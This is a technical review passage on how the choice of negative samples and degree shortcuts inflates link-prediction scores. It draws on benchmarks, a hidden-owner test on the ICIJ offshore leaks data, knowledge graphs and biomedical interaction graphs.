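The negatives that were hard by content lowered the text classifier's AUC by 0.137 but made the test slightly easier for a method that uses only degree. This may be because sites with similar content are often specialised services, many of which link to no other sites, so selecting for similar content would select low-degree sources. Whatever the cause, a tester who adopts hard negatives needs to rerun the blind baseline, because a lower AUC for the text classifier does not show that the test is harder for other methods.

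Matching changed which methods looked good. With random negatives, a classifier combining graph features and text had an AUC of 0.967, just below preferential attachment. With the closest matching, the classifier scored 0.672 and preferential attachment 0.550, while a graph autoencoder, a type of graph neural network, reached 0.906. The autoencoder's score is not evidence that links between sites helped much, because similar networks without message passing scored about 0.900 and a version using only the sites' text scored 0.907.

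The same study shows that degree-matched results do not always agree better with recommendation. Each method also ranked all possible targets for a given source. On this task, preferential attachment had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.165 and the combined classifier only 0.081, although the classifier had the higher AUC on matched pairs. The graph autoencoder scored highest, at 0.214. But a few directories supply most of the test links, and when every source counted equally, the autoencoder led by only 0.152 to 0.147. Popular sites do receive more links, so a ranking task can reward the use of degree information that the matched test removes. Whether degree is legitimate evidence therefore depends on how the predictions will be used.

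### Small improvements that disappear

New link prediction methods often beat older ones by less than 0.01 in AUC, while degree can contribute hundredths or tenths. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* tests whether one family of such improvements remains after matching.

The improvements address a known weakness of methods based on common neighbours, which give a score of zero to every pair that has none. An earlier researcher had proposed combining these methods with PageRank, a measure of a node's importance first used to rank web pages. The combined method multiplies the scores of pairs with common neighbours by a factor that depends on both nodes' importance, and gives other pairs a small score based on importance alone.

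On eight networks, with every non-edge used as a negative, this did not consistently improve six of the seven base methods. The multiplier could hardly have helped, because it changed no score by more than 0.02%. PageRank values add up to 1 over all nodes, so their products are tiny. PageRank also ranked nodes much as degree did, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.99 on the four networks the researchers checked.

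The researchers then replaced PageRank with DomiRank, a different measure of importance, and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. With this change, all seven base methods improved, by 0.001 to 0.009 on average. Up to this point, the results would have supported a conventional paper proposing a better method.

They then repeated the test with degree-matched negatives. This test used one negative per positive, so they also ran a version with one random negative per positive to check that the number of negatives made no difference. The table gives averages over the eight networks. Resource allocation counts common neighbours but gives less weight to those with many edges.

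| Method | Every non-edge | One random negative per positive | One degree-matched negative per positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential attachment | 0.774 | 0.773 | 0.508 |
| Resource allocation | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.853 |
| Resource allocation with DomiRank | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.842 |

The first two columns are almost identical, so the change in the third comes from which pairs the sampler draws. Six of the seven improvements became losses of 0.007 to 0.012, and the seventh, to preferential attachment, shrank from 0.0011 to 0.0006. Resource allocation did better without DomiRank on all eight networks. These conclusions were the same whether the node list came from the full graph or the residual graph, and whether the sampler drew one negative per positive or ten.

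The researchers explain that importance no longer separates the classes once the degrees match, so the added scores become nearly constant. That would account for gains falling to zero, but not for losses. The losses probably occur because linked pairs of high-degree nodes nearly always have common neighbours. The positives without common neighbours are therefore mostly pairs of low-degree nodes, while the matched negatives without common neighbours include more high-degree nodes. Ranking these pairs by importance then puts many negatives above positives they would otherwise tie with.

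A warning sign appeared before the matching, when every non-edge still counted as a negative. The researchers also counted how many hidden edges appeared at the top of each method's list, and by this measure, adding DomiRank made resource allocation slightly worse on seven of the eight networks.

### Negatives close to the positive

Matching degrees doesn't necessarily make a test difficult. On a Facebook network in the same reassessment, resource allocation still had an AUC of 0.984 with degree-matched negatives. Two popular users drawn at random often belong to different circles and share no friends, so counting common neighbours is enough to rule them out.

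Li, Shomer and colleagues found in *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2023) that, in three large benchmark graphs, the two nodes in almost all random negatives had no common neighbours. They also object that most benchmarks compare a positive with negatives involving unrelated nodes. If u is friends with a but not with b, a friend recommender needs to rank u–a above u–b, and how it scores an unrelated pair c–d doesn't matter.

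Their alternative, HeaRT, builds a separate set of 500 negatives for each positive. For a positive u–a, half of the negatives keep u and replace a, and the other half keep a and replace u. HeaRT selects replacements that look like plausible partners, rather than random nodes, using resource allocation, a version of PageRank centred on the kept node, and feature similarity.

Scores fell sharply under HeaRT. On a large citation network, the best mean reciprocal rank dropped from 0.898 to 0.234, even though each positive competed with 500 negatives instead of 1,000. Simpler methods also did better relative to complex ones. Across seven datasets, methods that did not combine a graph neural network with extra information about the pair ranked in the top three five times under the old procedure and ten times under HeaRT. On the citation network Cora, the graph autoencoder GAE rose from tenth of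 19 methods to first.

Some of that reordering may be noise in the old results. Under the old procedure, reciprocal ranks on Cora had an average standard deviation of 0.052 across training runs of the same method, and the top ten methods were only 0.079 apart. Under HeaRT, the standard deviation was 0.008. A more stable ranking is useful whether or not a shortcut caused the old one.

HeaRT therefore tests whether a method can distinguish a node's real partners from other nearby nodes, which degree matching does not test. But it removes only part of the degree shortcut. The node that stays in the pair has the same degree in the positive and the negative, while the true partner and its replacement may have different degrees. If replacements were random and degrees log-normal, the true partner would have the higher degree with probability Φ(s/√2), or 0.76 when s is 1. HeaRT's selection rules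 may narrow this gap or, as with the dark web's hard negatives, widen it. Li and colleagues did not test preferential attachment, so their results do not show which happens.

HeaRT has two other drawbacks. It uses resource allocation to pick the negatives, which puts resource allocation and similar methods at a disadvantage. Negatives that look like plausible partners are also more likely to be undiscovered positives. If 10% of them were actually edges, the AUC limit derived earlier would fall to 0.95.

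HeaRT also does not repair leaks on the positive side. On the collaboration network ogbl-collab, Li and colleagues found that two old methods beat every neural network under HeaRT. Katz, which counts paths between two nodes and gives less weight to longer ones, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.472, and shortest-path length had 0.467. The best neural network had 0.324. The old methods did better because researchers often collaborate again, so some test positives already had an edge in the training graph, and a shortest-path method can spot such pairs at once.

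### Choosing which edges to hide

Degree matching and HeaRT both change the negatives, but the selection effect also depends on how the tester picks the positives. Bi, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction*, varied this choice on 45 networks. They kept 80% of the edges and hid the rest, weighting each edge's selection to be kept by its degree product raised to a power β. When β is 0, every edge is equally likely to be kept. A negative β tends to keep edges between low-degree nodes and hide those between hubs, while a positive β does the opposite.

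Every method ranked all pairs without a visible edge, so the non-edges were the same throughout. Besides Katz, the table includes two methods that use only the part of the graph near a pair. Local path counts paths of two and three steps, and local random walk estimates how likely a short walk from one node is to reach the other.

| β | Edges more likely to be hidden | Katz | Local path | Local random walk |
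|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | between high-degree nodes, strongly | 0.803 | 0.790 | 0.786 |
| −1 | between high-degree nodes | 0.816 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
| 0 | all equally | 0.741 | 0.764 | 0.777 |
| 1 | between low-degree nodes | 0.566 | 0.628 | 0.652 |
| 2 | between low-degree nodes, strongly | 0.528 | 0.581 | 0.606 |

Katz is the worst of the three methods when the hidden edges are random and the best when they mostly join hubs. The AUC of TSAA, a fourth method with adjustable settings, barely changed, staying between 0.53 and 0.58.

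The log-normal formula suggests why most scores fall. Suppose a tester hides a small share of the edges, choosing each with probability proportional to its degree product raised to the power g. The AUC of preferential attachment is then Φ((1 + g)s). With s = 1, it is 0.84 when edges are hidden at random (g = 0) and 0.93 when g is 0.5. When g is −1, it is exactly 0.5, because the nodes of the hidden edges then have the same degrees as random nodes. Hiding edges in inverse proportion to their degree product could therefore remove the selection effect without changing the negatives.

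Such a test would also be harder for a legitimate reason. Edges between low-degree nodes have few other edges around them, so a method has less information to use. Bi and colleagues explain the low scores this way. The drop in Katz's AUC from 0.741 to 0.566 probably reflects both a weaker degree shortcut and this lack of information, and the AUCs alone cannot separate the two effects. Running preferential attachment on the same splits would help, but they did not include it among the eight methods they tested.

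Bi and colleagues also examined the validation set, the edges a tester holds back to adjust a method's settings. Overall, choosing these edges in the same way as the test edges did about as well as choosing them at random, but in a few cases the difference was large. With β at −2, choosing them like the test edges raised the AUC of TSAA from 0.529 to 0.624 but lowered that of Katz from 0.803 to 0.560, probably because hiding hub edges twice leaves few of them in the graph for Katz to use. Some other ways of choosing validation edges did better than both, but Bi and colleagues identified the best ones by their test scores, so those gains are optimistic.

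Bi and colleagues cite earlier work that found missing links to be more common between low-degree nodes. If that is true of a given network, a test that hides edges at random is easier than predicting the links that are actually missing, even if the tester has matched the negatives perfectly.

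## Hidden owners in the offshore leaks: a test whose correct score is known

Matching negatives to positives usually lowers the AUC, but we rarely know the correct score, so we can't tell whether the AUC has fallen far enough. In a test on leaked records of offshore companies, theory gives the correct score for about a fifth of the owners that a method has to find. If a method scores higher than that on those owners, the difference must come from how the tester built the test.

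The Offshore Leaks Database, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) compiled from the Panama Papers, the Pandora Papers and three other leaks, holds records on 814,344 offshore entities, such as companies and trusts. Its other nodes include addresses, intermediaries (usually law firms or banks that help clients obtain an entity) and what ICIJ calls officers, the people or companies with a role in an entity. One such role is beneficial owner, the true owner of a company, whose identity is often secret.

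The database contains 84,172 edges between a beneficial owner and an entity. In 2026 a researcher deleted all of them and tested whether link prediction could recover them from the rest of the graph. If it could, the same methods might identify owners whom the records never name.

The standard procedure hides a random share of all edges, so most nodes keep some. This test hides every edge of one type, so an owner with no recorded address and no other role has no edges left. That happened to 20.6% of the owners.

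### Why isolated owners give an AUC of exactly 0.5

Suppose the data link entity X to an address, and entity Y to an address and a law firm. Ann owns X, Ben owns Y, and neither person has any other edge. The tester then deletes the ownership edges. The argument from there has four steps.

1. Swap Ann and Ben. Neither has an edge, so the swap changes no edge in the graph, and X stays where it was.
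2. A method that uses only the structure of the graph cannot depend on what the nodes are called. It must therefore give Ann–X and Ben–X the same score.
3. The test compares the positive Ann–X with the negative Ben–X. They tie, which counts as half a win.
4. The same is true whenever the tester compares an isolated owner with another isolated owner, so the AUC is exactly 0.5.

A random guesser would also average 0.5, but with this many owners its AUC would typically differ from that by about 0.004. A structural method scores exactly 0.5 because every comparison is a tie.

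Shao, Käfer and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Level Automorphism in GNNs*, describe the same limit for graph neural networks in general. If the nodes can be relabelled so that every edge stays in place and one node takes another's position, a standard network gives both nodes the same representation. Standard networks also score some pairs of nodes alike even though the pairs are structurally different. In a triangular prism, which is two triangles joined by three edges, no such relabelling turns a triangle edge into a joining edge. But every node has three neighbours, so a standard network gives all nine edges the same score.

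A more powerful network can overcome the second problem but not the first. SEAL, for instance, marks the two nodes of a pair before processing the graph around them, so it can distinguish the two kinds of edge in the prism. But according to *Labeling Trick* (2020), even the most expressive structural representation has to give the same value to two pairs that a relabelling can exchange, such as Ann–X and Ben–X.

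The theorem doesn't cover methods that use names or other outside information. It also doesn't cover methods that learn a separate list of numbers for every node, but those methods have no edges from which to learn about Ann, so they can only break the tie at random.

### Owners who keep some edges

For each entity, the researcher compared the true owner with another beneficial owner who had the same number of remaining edges. A simple score based on short paths between owner and entity had an AUC of 0.500 for owners with no remaining edges, 0.559 for those with one and 0.955 for those with 41 or more. A trained graph neural network also scored 0.500 for owners with no remaining edges, and between 0.67 and 0.87 for the others.

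An owner's edges help the path-based score only if they lead towards the owned entity. In the Pandora Papers, which supply 37,123 of the ownership edges, the score's AUC stayed at 0.500 even for owners with 16 to 40 edges. Almost none of those owners had a path of three steps or fewer to the entity they owned. Their edges typically led to addresses and intermediaries that served other entities. In the Paradise Papers, 99% of owners with 41 or more edges had a path of three steps or fewer, and the AUC for that group was 0.989.

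The researcher also grouped nodes by their surroundings. Each node starts with a label, and in every round it gets a new one based on its old label and its neighbours' labels. Owners with a unique label had an AUC of 0.795, compared with 0.519 for owners who shared a label with at least a thousand others. The difference remained among owners with four to seven edges, whose AUC ranged from 0.81 down to 0.50. Two nodes with the same number of edges can have very different surroundings, so degree matching is a loose control.

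Choosing negatives with the same label as the true owner lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.791 to 0.763 for owners with four to seven edges. The AUC stayed above 0.5 because two owners can have similar surroundings in different parts of the graph, with only one of them near the entity.

### Four ways to choose the wrong negatives

The researcher found four choices of negatives that produced much higher scores.

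| Negative | Owners tested | Fair AUC | Inflated AUC | What the inflated score measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A node sharing the entity's address | All | 0.577 | 0.985 | Whether the candidate lacks that address |
| A node connected to the entity | All | 0.577 | 0.989 | Whether the candidate is disconnected from the entity |
| The same owner with a different entity | Isolated | 0.500 | 0.765 | Whether the entity tends to have a hidden owner |
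| An officer of any kind | With one edge | 0.670 | 0.876 | Whether the candidate looks like an owner |

A tester might reasonably pick false candidates who share the company's address to make the test harder. Because the true owner usually has a different address, a classifier trained on these examples learns that a shared address means "not the owner". An investigator who applied that rule would exclude everyone whose address links them to the company.

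Connected negatives cause the same problem more directly. After the deletion, 76.2% of owners are in a separate part of the graph from the entity they own, while every negative is in the same part as the entity. The rule "choose the disconnected candidate" therefore picks the true owner in 76.2% of comparisons and ties in the rest, which gives an AUC of 0.88. Distances within the connected part could account for the rest of the 0.989 AUC. The true owner is disconnected only because the tester deleted the ownership edge, and using only connected negatives makes the effect of that deletion as large as possible.

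No structural method could reach either score in a fair test. If isolated owners make up 20.6% of the test and each contributes 0.5, a method that ranked all the other owners perfectly would have an AUC of 0.206 × 0.5 + 0.794, or about 0.90.

The third error is to build negatives by keeping the owner and changing the entity. Ann–X and Ann–Y can have different scores because the law firm has an edge to only one of the two entities. Ann has no edges, so the difference can only reflect the entities. The entity alone can help predict the label. For example, ICIJ added more than 175,000 entities from the Bahamas leak, and none has a recorded beneficial owner. If a tester drew negative entities from the whole database, over a fifth would come from this leak, which supplies no positives. A model that recognized only those entities would have an AUC of about 0.61.

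The fourth error is to keep the entity but draw the other candidate from officers of every kind. A model can then do well by recognizing owners in general. One likely clue is the type of edge that remains. An owner who has lost the ownership edge may be linked only to an address, while an ordinary officer with a single edge is usually linked to an entity, because an officer is by definition someone with a role in one.

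A fifth error comes from matching names rather than choosing negatives. Merging an isolated owner's node with others of the same name can give it edges, but about a quarter of the matches that seemed to help were spurious, mostly because common names match almost every time. ICIJ warns that many people in the database have the same or similar names.

### An isolated officer must be an owner

ICIJ removed "isolated entities or people with no apparent connections" before publishing the data, so here too a node with no edges in the residual graph must have had at least one edge deleted. The tester deletes only ownership edges, so we can infer that an isolated officer is an owner, although the researcher did not say so.

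A tester who drew negatives from all officers without matching degree would get a badly misleading result. The average of 1.18 ownership edges per owner implies that about 15,000 owners are isolated, or 2% of the roughly 771,000 officers. The rule "choose the candidate with no edges" would rank an isolated owner above 98% of random officers and tie it with the rest. The AUC for these owners would be 0.99, although their correct score is 0.5.

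The theorem still holds, because it covers only comparisons between isolated owners, and most of these negatives are not isolated. An investigator can infer from the rule that Ann owns something, but not what she owns. For any given entity, all 15,000 isolated owners get the same score, so an investigator who picked one would have roughly a 1 in 15,000 chance of finding the right person. The clue is also unavailable in real use, because an owner who appears nowhere in the extracted records is not in the database at all.

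The inference also explains why the fourth error doesn't show up among isolated owners. If the tester matches negatives by degree, the only officers available as negatives for an isolated owner are other isolated owners, so the AUC stays at 0.500. The error appears only for owners with edges, for whom theory doesn't give the correct score.

### What the negatives keep fixed

A short calculation explains the third and fourth errors. As with degree, the best possible score for a pair is its frequency among positives divided by its frequency among negatives. Let P(e) be the share of positives that involve entity e, and P(o | e) the share of those in which the owner is o. If the tester keeps the entity and draws another owner with probability q(o), the best score is

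P(e) × P(o | e) / (P(e) × q(o)) = P(o | e) / q(o)

If the tester makes each negative by keeping the entity and changing the owner, the entity's frequency doesn't help distinguish positives from negatives, so a model gains nothing by learning which entities have hidden owners. If the tester keeps the owner and changes the entity, the owner's frequency doesn't help, but the entity's still can.

When the graph contains no information about who owns what, P(o | e) equals P(o), the owner's share of all positives, and the best score for a candidate is P(o)/q(o). This ratio is the same for every candidate only if the owners in the negatives follow the same distribution as the true owners. Otherwise, a model can score above 0.5 by recognizing the kind of node that is more common among positives than among negatives.

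Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Temporal Link Predictor Is Blind to Who Is Active*, prove the cancellation for graphs with timed interactions, such as payments between accounts. Testers usually make a negative by keeping the sender and changing the recipient, so information about which senders are active doesn't improve a model's score. When the negatives come from past interactions, which can have other senders, activity becomes very informative. Zhang and colleagues built a score with fewer than 20 parameters that uses only the sender's recent activity. With these negatives, it beat two much larger models, DyGFormer and TPNet, on four of five datasets. On UCI, one of the four, its average precision (a measure that rewards placing positives near the top of a ranking) was 0.918, compared with 0.863 for TPNet.

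Zhang and colleagues treat activity as useful evidence that other models lack, and it is useful to a bank predicting the next payment. But a high score on the same test would not show that a model can predict whom an account will pay.

### Random entities in knowledge graphs

Researchers were drawing negatives from the wrong population long before the offshore study. In a knowledge graph, each edge has a type, such as "lives in" or "speaks". A common test gives a model an edge's type and one of its ends, then has the model rank the true other end against randomly chosen entities.

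*What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?* (Douglas, Simkin and colleagues, 2021) examined a benchmark of this kind with 2.5 million entities from Wikidata and 500 random negatives per question. Only about 250 of the entities are languages, so for a question about which language someone speaks, there is about a 5% chance that the negatives include any language. A model can therefore usually answer correctly by choosing the only language on the list. Across the test set, only about 10% of questions had any negative of the right type.

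Douglas and colleagues built a blind baseline that ignored the person or thing in the question and ranked candidates by how often they appeared with that type of edge. It had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.23, compared with 0.43 for TransE, a widely used model. When they drew half of the negatives from entities that occur with the same type of edge, TransE's score fell to 0.13.

The new negatives also changed how much TransE appeared to rely on edge types. With random negatives, replacing every edge type with a single label lowered its score from 0.43 to 0.36, which suggests that it hardly used the types. With the more plausible negatives, the same change lowered the score by more than half, from 0.13 to 0.06.

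Random negatives can also hide a poor ranking because there are too few of them. Suppose 1,000 of the 2.5 million entities score higher than the correct answer. A random sample of 500 contains 0.2 of those 1,000 on average, so the correct answer comes first about 82% of the time, although its true rank is 1,001. *Are We Wasting Time?* (2024) makes the general argument and recommends drawing negatives from more credible candidates.

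### A rule for fair negatives, and its limits

The offshore researcher recommends the following procedure for testing whether a method can identify a hidden endpoint.

1. Delete every target edge from the graph the method uses.
2. Keep the known endpoint and change the one the method has to identify. For hidden owners, this means keeping the entity.
3. Draw the alternative from the same population as the true endpoint, with the same degree or, better, the same structural position.
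4. Treat a pair with no recorded edge as unknown, not as false.
5. If the method matches names, report results for rare and common names separately.
6. Report results by how many nodes share the endpoint's structural position.

The fourth step makes little difference in these data. With 1.18 ownership edges per owner and about 60,000 entities with a recorded owner, a random negative has less than a 2 in 100,000 chance of being an undiscovered positive. The third step is harder to apply, because a tester can define the population more or less narrowly. The Pandora records alone came from 14 service providers, and ICIJ had to process each provider's files differently. If the true owner and the alternative come from different providers, a model might tell them apart by how the records are organized. But if the match is so close that the alternative is structurally identical to the true owner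 even in relation to the entity, every method scores 0.5 and the test is uninformative.

The evidence for the procedure comes from one database, and only four of its five leaks include ownership labels. The researcher used a set of decision trees with path counts and similar features instead of training a full subgraph network such as SEAL. The trees improved on the simple path-based score by at most about 0.02. A full network must also score 0.5 for isolated owners, but it might do better for the rest. The test covers only owners whom ICIJ could extract from the files systematically. Ownership information is often buried in emails and internal notes, so the owners in the database may be easier to find than those who are missing.

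Immunologists disagree about whether drawing negatives from the same population is best. Researchers want to predict which T cell receptors bind to which epitopes, small protein fragments displayed on other cells. Laboratories have tested few non-binding pairs, so most researchers construct their negatives. Some pair an epitope with receptors from the blood of healthy donors. Others use swapping, in which they pair an epitope with receptors known to bind to a different one.

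Wang, Lu and Suo (2026), in *Bridging model performance and clinical utility in T cell receptor‐epitope binding prediction*, favour swapping. They cite an evaluation of 50 published models and report that models trained with donor receptors tend to learn differences between datasets, such as how a laboratory processed its samples. These models did much worse when the negatives were receptors known to bind other epitopes. *The pitfalls of negative data bias for the T-cell epitope specificity challenge* describes a similar failure in an earlier model, whose performance on new epitopes fell to chance in a more realistic test.

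In *Modeling TCR‐Epitope Recognition Specificity*, Gfeller, Racle and Roessner (2026) are less convinced by swapped negatives. A few well-studied epitopes have many known receptors and so supply many of these negatives. A model can learn to recognize and reject those receptors without learning anything about the epitope being tested. The known receptors may also come from different laboratories, so swapping doesn't necessarily remove the differences between datasets. And when a doctor sequences a patient's blood, most of the receptors are unknown, which makes the sample more like the donor negatives.

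The same objection applies to the offshore test. An investigator usually doesn't know which officers are beneficial owners, so a model that identifies likely owners could save time. The inflated 0.876 might partly reflect that ability, although some of it could disappear in real use, where nobody has deleted the ownership edges. The score is not evidence that the model can identify which company an owner is hiding.

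## Biomedical graphs: do trained models use the degree difference, and is it an error to use it?

A degree-only baseline can show that a test set contains a shortcut, but not whether a trained model uses it. Researchers working on biomedical graphs have tested this in two ways. Some change the negatives so that degree no longer separates the classes, then measure how far the score falls. Others shuffle the edges while keeping every node's degree, then measure how much of the score remains. The two methods at first appear to give opposite results.

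### Changing the negatives

In *Node-degree aware edge sampling mitigates inflated classification performance*, Cappelletti, Rekerle and colleagues (2024) changed how negatives are sampled. Their first task was to predict synthetic lethality. Two genes are synthetic lethal if a cell survives losing either one but dies if it loses both. The team combined 2,445 such pairs from publications with a network of protein interactions. The average gene has 2.8 synthetic lethal partners, but the 20 genes with the most partners average 105.9, and 85% of the pairs include at least one of those 20.

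The team compared two samplers. Uniform sampling picks two nodes at random. Degree-aware sampling picks two edges at random and joins the first node of one to the second node of the other. This is nearly the same as the degree-matched sampler that Aiyappa and colleagues used on 90 graphs.

Seven methods then turned each node into a list of numbers, and a perceptron, a single-layer neural network, classified the pairs. The team scored the classifications with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. The table gives the results for one of these methods, Walklets SkipGram, which learns from random walks on the graph.

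| Task | Uniform negatives | Degree-aware negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic lethal gene pairs | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Drugs and the proteins they act on | 0.90 | 0.17 |

If the errors fell equally on both classes, the second row would correspond to an accuracy of 95% with uniform negatives and 58.5% with degree-aware ones.

Part of the fall may have causes other than degree. Two hubs often have neighbours in common, so the nodes in a degree-aware negative pair are probably also closer together in the graph than those in a uniform one. Node types may also matter on the drug-protein graph, which includes diseases. The published pseudocode for uniform sampling draws from all nodes. Unless the software restricts the draw, some negatives would pair two diseases, and a model could reject those without using degree.

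Cappelletti and colleagues found that HOPE, which builds its lists of numbers from counts of common neighbours, scored about the same on synthetic lethality with both kinds of negatives. A degree difference in the test set therefore doesn't raise every model's score.

Degree-aware sampling can also create a new shortcut. The top 20 genes have 20 × 105.9 = 2,118 edge ends, or 43% of the total, and appear in 2,081 different pairs, so only 37 pairs, or 1.5% of known pairs, join two of them. If the sampler ignores the order in which the data list each pair, it joins two of these genes in about 19% of draws, or roughly 15% after discarding known pairs. A model could then learn to reject pairs of high-degree genes, even though each gene appears in the right number of negatives.

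### Shuffling the edges

Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage*, shuffled the edges instead. They studied drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs, in three knowledge graphs. The model has to rank the diseases a given drug might treat, or the drugs that might treat a given disease.

Suppose a graph links metformin to diabetes and aspirin to headache. The shuffle pairs drugs and diseases at random, so metformin might now be linked to headache, but every drug and disease keeps the same number of links. Brière and colleagues shuffled the graph before splitting the data, so the test edges are random too. A model that relied only on degree should score about the same on the original and shuffled graphs.

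| Graph | Model | Mean reciprocal rank, original | Mean reciprocal rank, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShepherdKG | RESCAL | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| ShepherdKG | ANALOGY | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| ShepherdKG | ComplEx | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| BioKG | GCNmax | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| BioKG | GAT | 0.43 | 0.22 |

The first three models learn a separate list of numbers for every entity, and their scores collapsed. The last two are graph neural networks, and GCNmax's score barely fell. The other combinations are less informative. With or without shuffling, the graph neural networks scored below 0.07 on ShepherdKG and the simpler models scored at most 0.07 on BioKG. The third graph, Hetionet, had only 76 test edges of this type.

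The abstract of the 2025 preprint reported no evidence that models rely on degree. The published version claims only that there is no evidence of predictions "driven by degree alone", which fits the GCNmax result better. Brière and colleagues suggest that GCNmax may have used other structural features that survive the shuffle. But the shuffle paired drugs with diseases at random, so these features cannot indicate which drug treats which disease. They can only help the model identify drugs and diseases that tend to have many edges of this type. A score of 0.50 on random pairs is still surprisingly high. Either a few entities account for a large share of the test edges, or some other leak survived the shuffle.

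### Why both results can be true

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Cappelletti and colleagues | Brière and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Gene–gene, drug–protein | Drug–disease |
| What they changed | Negatives | Edges in training and test data |
| Task | Classify a pair as linked or not | Rank all entities as the missing end |
| Models | Embeddings from walks or matrices, with a perceptron | Seven models with separate entity embeddings, three graph neural networks |
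| Measure | Matthews correlation | Mean reciprocal rank |

How much a model gains from using degree depends mostly on the task and the measure. When a model ranks diseases for one drug, the drug's degree is the same for every candidate, so only the diseases' degrees can help. Mean reciprocal rank is also low unless the correct answer is usually near the very top. Suppose there are 10,000 candidates, and ranking by degree always puts the correct one in the top 1,000, with every position there equally likely. The AUC is about 0.95, but the mean reciprocal rank is only 0.0075. Degree can therefore account for most of the score on a classification test but hardly affect the score on a ranking test on the same graph.

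So the results do not really conflict. On ShepherdKG, degree alone cannot explain RESCAL's score of 0.27, although it may contribute. On BioKG, a model could get most of GCNmax's score without any information about specific pairs. The shuffle can also miss shortcuts other than degree. Brière and colleagues cite a study of drug combinations in which shuffling edges revealed no shortcut. Shuffling the edges' weights as well showed that the models were using each node's total weight.

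### Protein models that never receive the graph

A model can learn degree even if its input contains no graph. *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction* (Bernett, Blumenthal and List, 2024) examined six neural networks that predict whether two proteins interact from their amino acid sequences alone. Developers of such models often report accuracies of 95% to 99%.

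When negatives are sampled uniformly, a protein with many known interactions has mostly positive training examples, and one with few has mostly negative examples. A network can use the sequence just to identify the protein, learn how often that protein was positive, and ignore the other protein in the pair. To calculate how well this would work, Bernett and colleagues counted the positive test pairs that include a protein with mostly positive training examples, and the negative test pairs that include one with mostly negative examples. They then assumed that a model gets all of these right and guesses the rest.

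| Dataset | Positives the rule covers | Negatives the rule covers | Expected accuracy | Median accuracy in earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | 87% | 86% | 93.25% | 98.43% |
| Pan | 92% | 90% | 95.5% | 96.82% |
| Richoux, strict version | 40% | 51% | 72.75% | 77.29% |

The first two datasets have uniform negatives. The third was meant to remove the influence of hubs, and accuracy is much lower on it.

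To check whether networks learn this way, Bernett and colleagues rewired the interactions in the training data, keeping each protein's expected degree, but left the real interactions in the test data. The rewired pairs make no biological sense, yet test performance fell only slightly. Unlike Brière and colleagues' shuffle, this design shows that a network can score well on real interactions using only what it learns from degree. A network trained on real interactions may learn more than that, but the extra information added little to the score.

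*Negative sampling strategies impact the prediction of scale-free biomolecular network interactions* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models use degree. With random negatives, a random forest trained on sequence features had an AUC of 0.993 on a dataset of RNA–protein interactions. Among the positives, the rank correlation between a pair's degree and the forest's predicted probability was 0.826. Another forest, "Noise-RF", apparently received random numbers in place of sequences. It had the same AUC and a correlation of 0.912. Random numbers contain no biological information, but if each molecule always has the same ones, they identify it as well as a sequence does.

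### Scrambling what the edges mean

A model can also learn from the edge types in a knowledge graph, such as "treats" or "binds". Sosa, Neculae and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating the semantics-topology trade-off for knowledge inference-based pharmacological discovery*, tested whether hubs make models neglect edge types. They randomly scrambled all edge types except those the model had to predict, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting which drugs treat which diseases. They repeated the experiment after deleting three quarters of the edges, mostly those attached to hubs.

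| Graph | Model | Loss from scrambling, full graph | Loss from scrambling, hubs thinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNBR | TransE | 16% | 30% |
| GNBR | RotatE | 2% | 22% |
| Hetionet | TransE | 34% | 75% |
| Hetionet | RotatE | 23% | 60% |

When Sosa and colleagues deleted edges without regard to degree, RotatE's loss rose only to 7% on GNBR and 28% on Hetionet. Removing edges from the hubs therefore had an effect beyond making the graph smaller. They conclude that models depend on edge types once the models can no longer rely on degree.

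A second experiment makes this less certain. Instead of scrambling the edge types, Sosa and colleagues replaced them with a single type, "relates". This also removes their meaning, but the resulting drop in performance hardly depended on how many hub edges remained. If models needed edge types more after the thinning, this drop should have grown too. Unlike the replacement, scrambling adds false information, which may hurt performance more in a sparse graph. The test edges also came from the thinned graph, so they differed between conditions.

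### Evidence or artifact

Researchers have argued since at least 2010 over whether a model should get credit for using degree. In *Simple sequence-based kernels do not predict protein–protein interactions*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2010) found that hub proteins inflated the reported accuracy of models that use simple sequence features, such as counts of three-letter stretches. They then tested with balanced negatives, in which each protein has the same degree as it does among the positives, and concluded that simple sequence features contain too little information to be useful. Features based on protein domains, their functional units, had some value.

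Park and Marcotte disputed this in *Revisiting the negative example sampling problem for predicting protein-protein interactions* (2011). They argue that researchers can train on whichever negatives produce the best model, even a biased sample, but need to test on an unbiased sample of non-interacting pairs so that the score applies to the whole population of pairs. By this standard, a balanced test set is biased. They conclude that both sequence features and the "hubbiness" of proteins help to predict interactions.

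Suppose one protein interacts with 200 of 20,000 others and another with 10. A random partner is 20 times as likely to interact with the first, so a laboratory that can test only one pair should choose the first protein. A balanced test does not reward a model for using this difference. But a laboratory that already works on one of the two proteins wants to know which partners that protein has, and the protein's own degree cannot help with that. The partners' degrees might help, but they rank the partners in the same order for every protein.

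The right test therefore depends on what a researcher claims. Random negatives suit the claim that a model can find interactions anywhere in the population, while balanced negatives suit the claim that it can recognize which two proteins fit together. According to Bernett and colleagues, developers of sequence models usually make the second claim, at least implicitly, so Yu and colleagues were right to ask for a test that a model cannot pass using degree alone. Cappelletti and colleagues also match their sampler to a use, since a biologist looking for new partners of a well-known cancer gene will consider pairs that resemble the degree-aware negatives more than the uniform ones. Cappelletti and colleagues recommend reporting results with both.

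Park and Marcotte's argument also assumes that recorded degree reflects real biology, but it may partly reflect how much scientists have studied a protein. The 20 hubs in the synthetic lethality data include TP53, KRAS, MYC and EGFR, which are among the most studied cancer genes. Sosa and colleagues warn that graph structure may show which fields have received the most funding.

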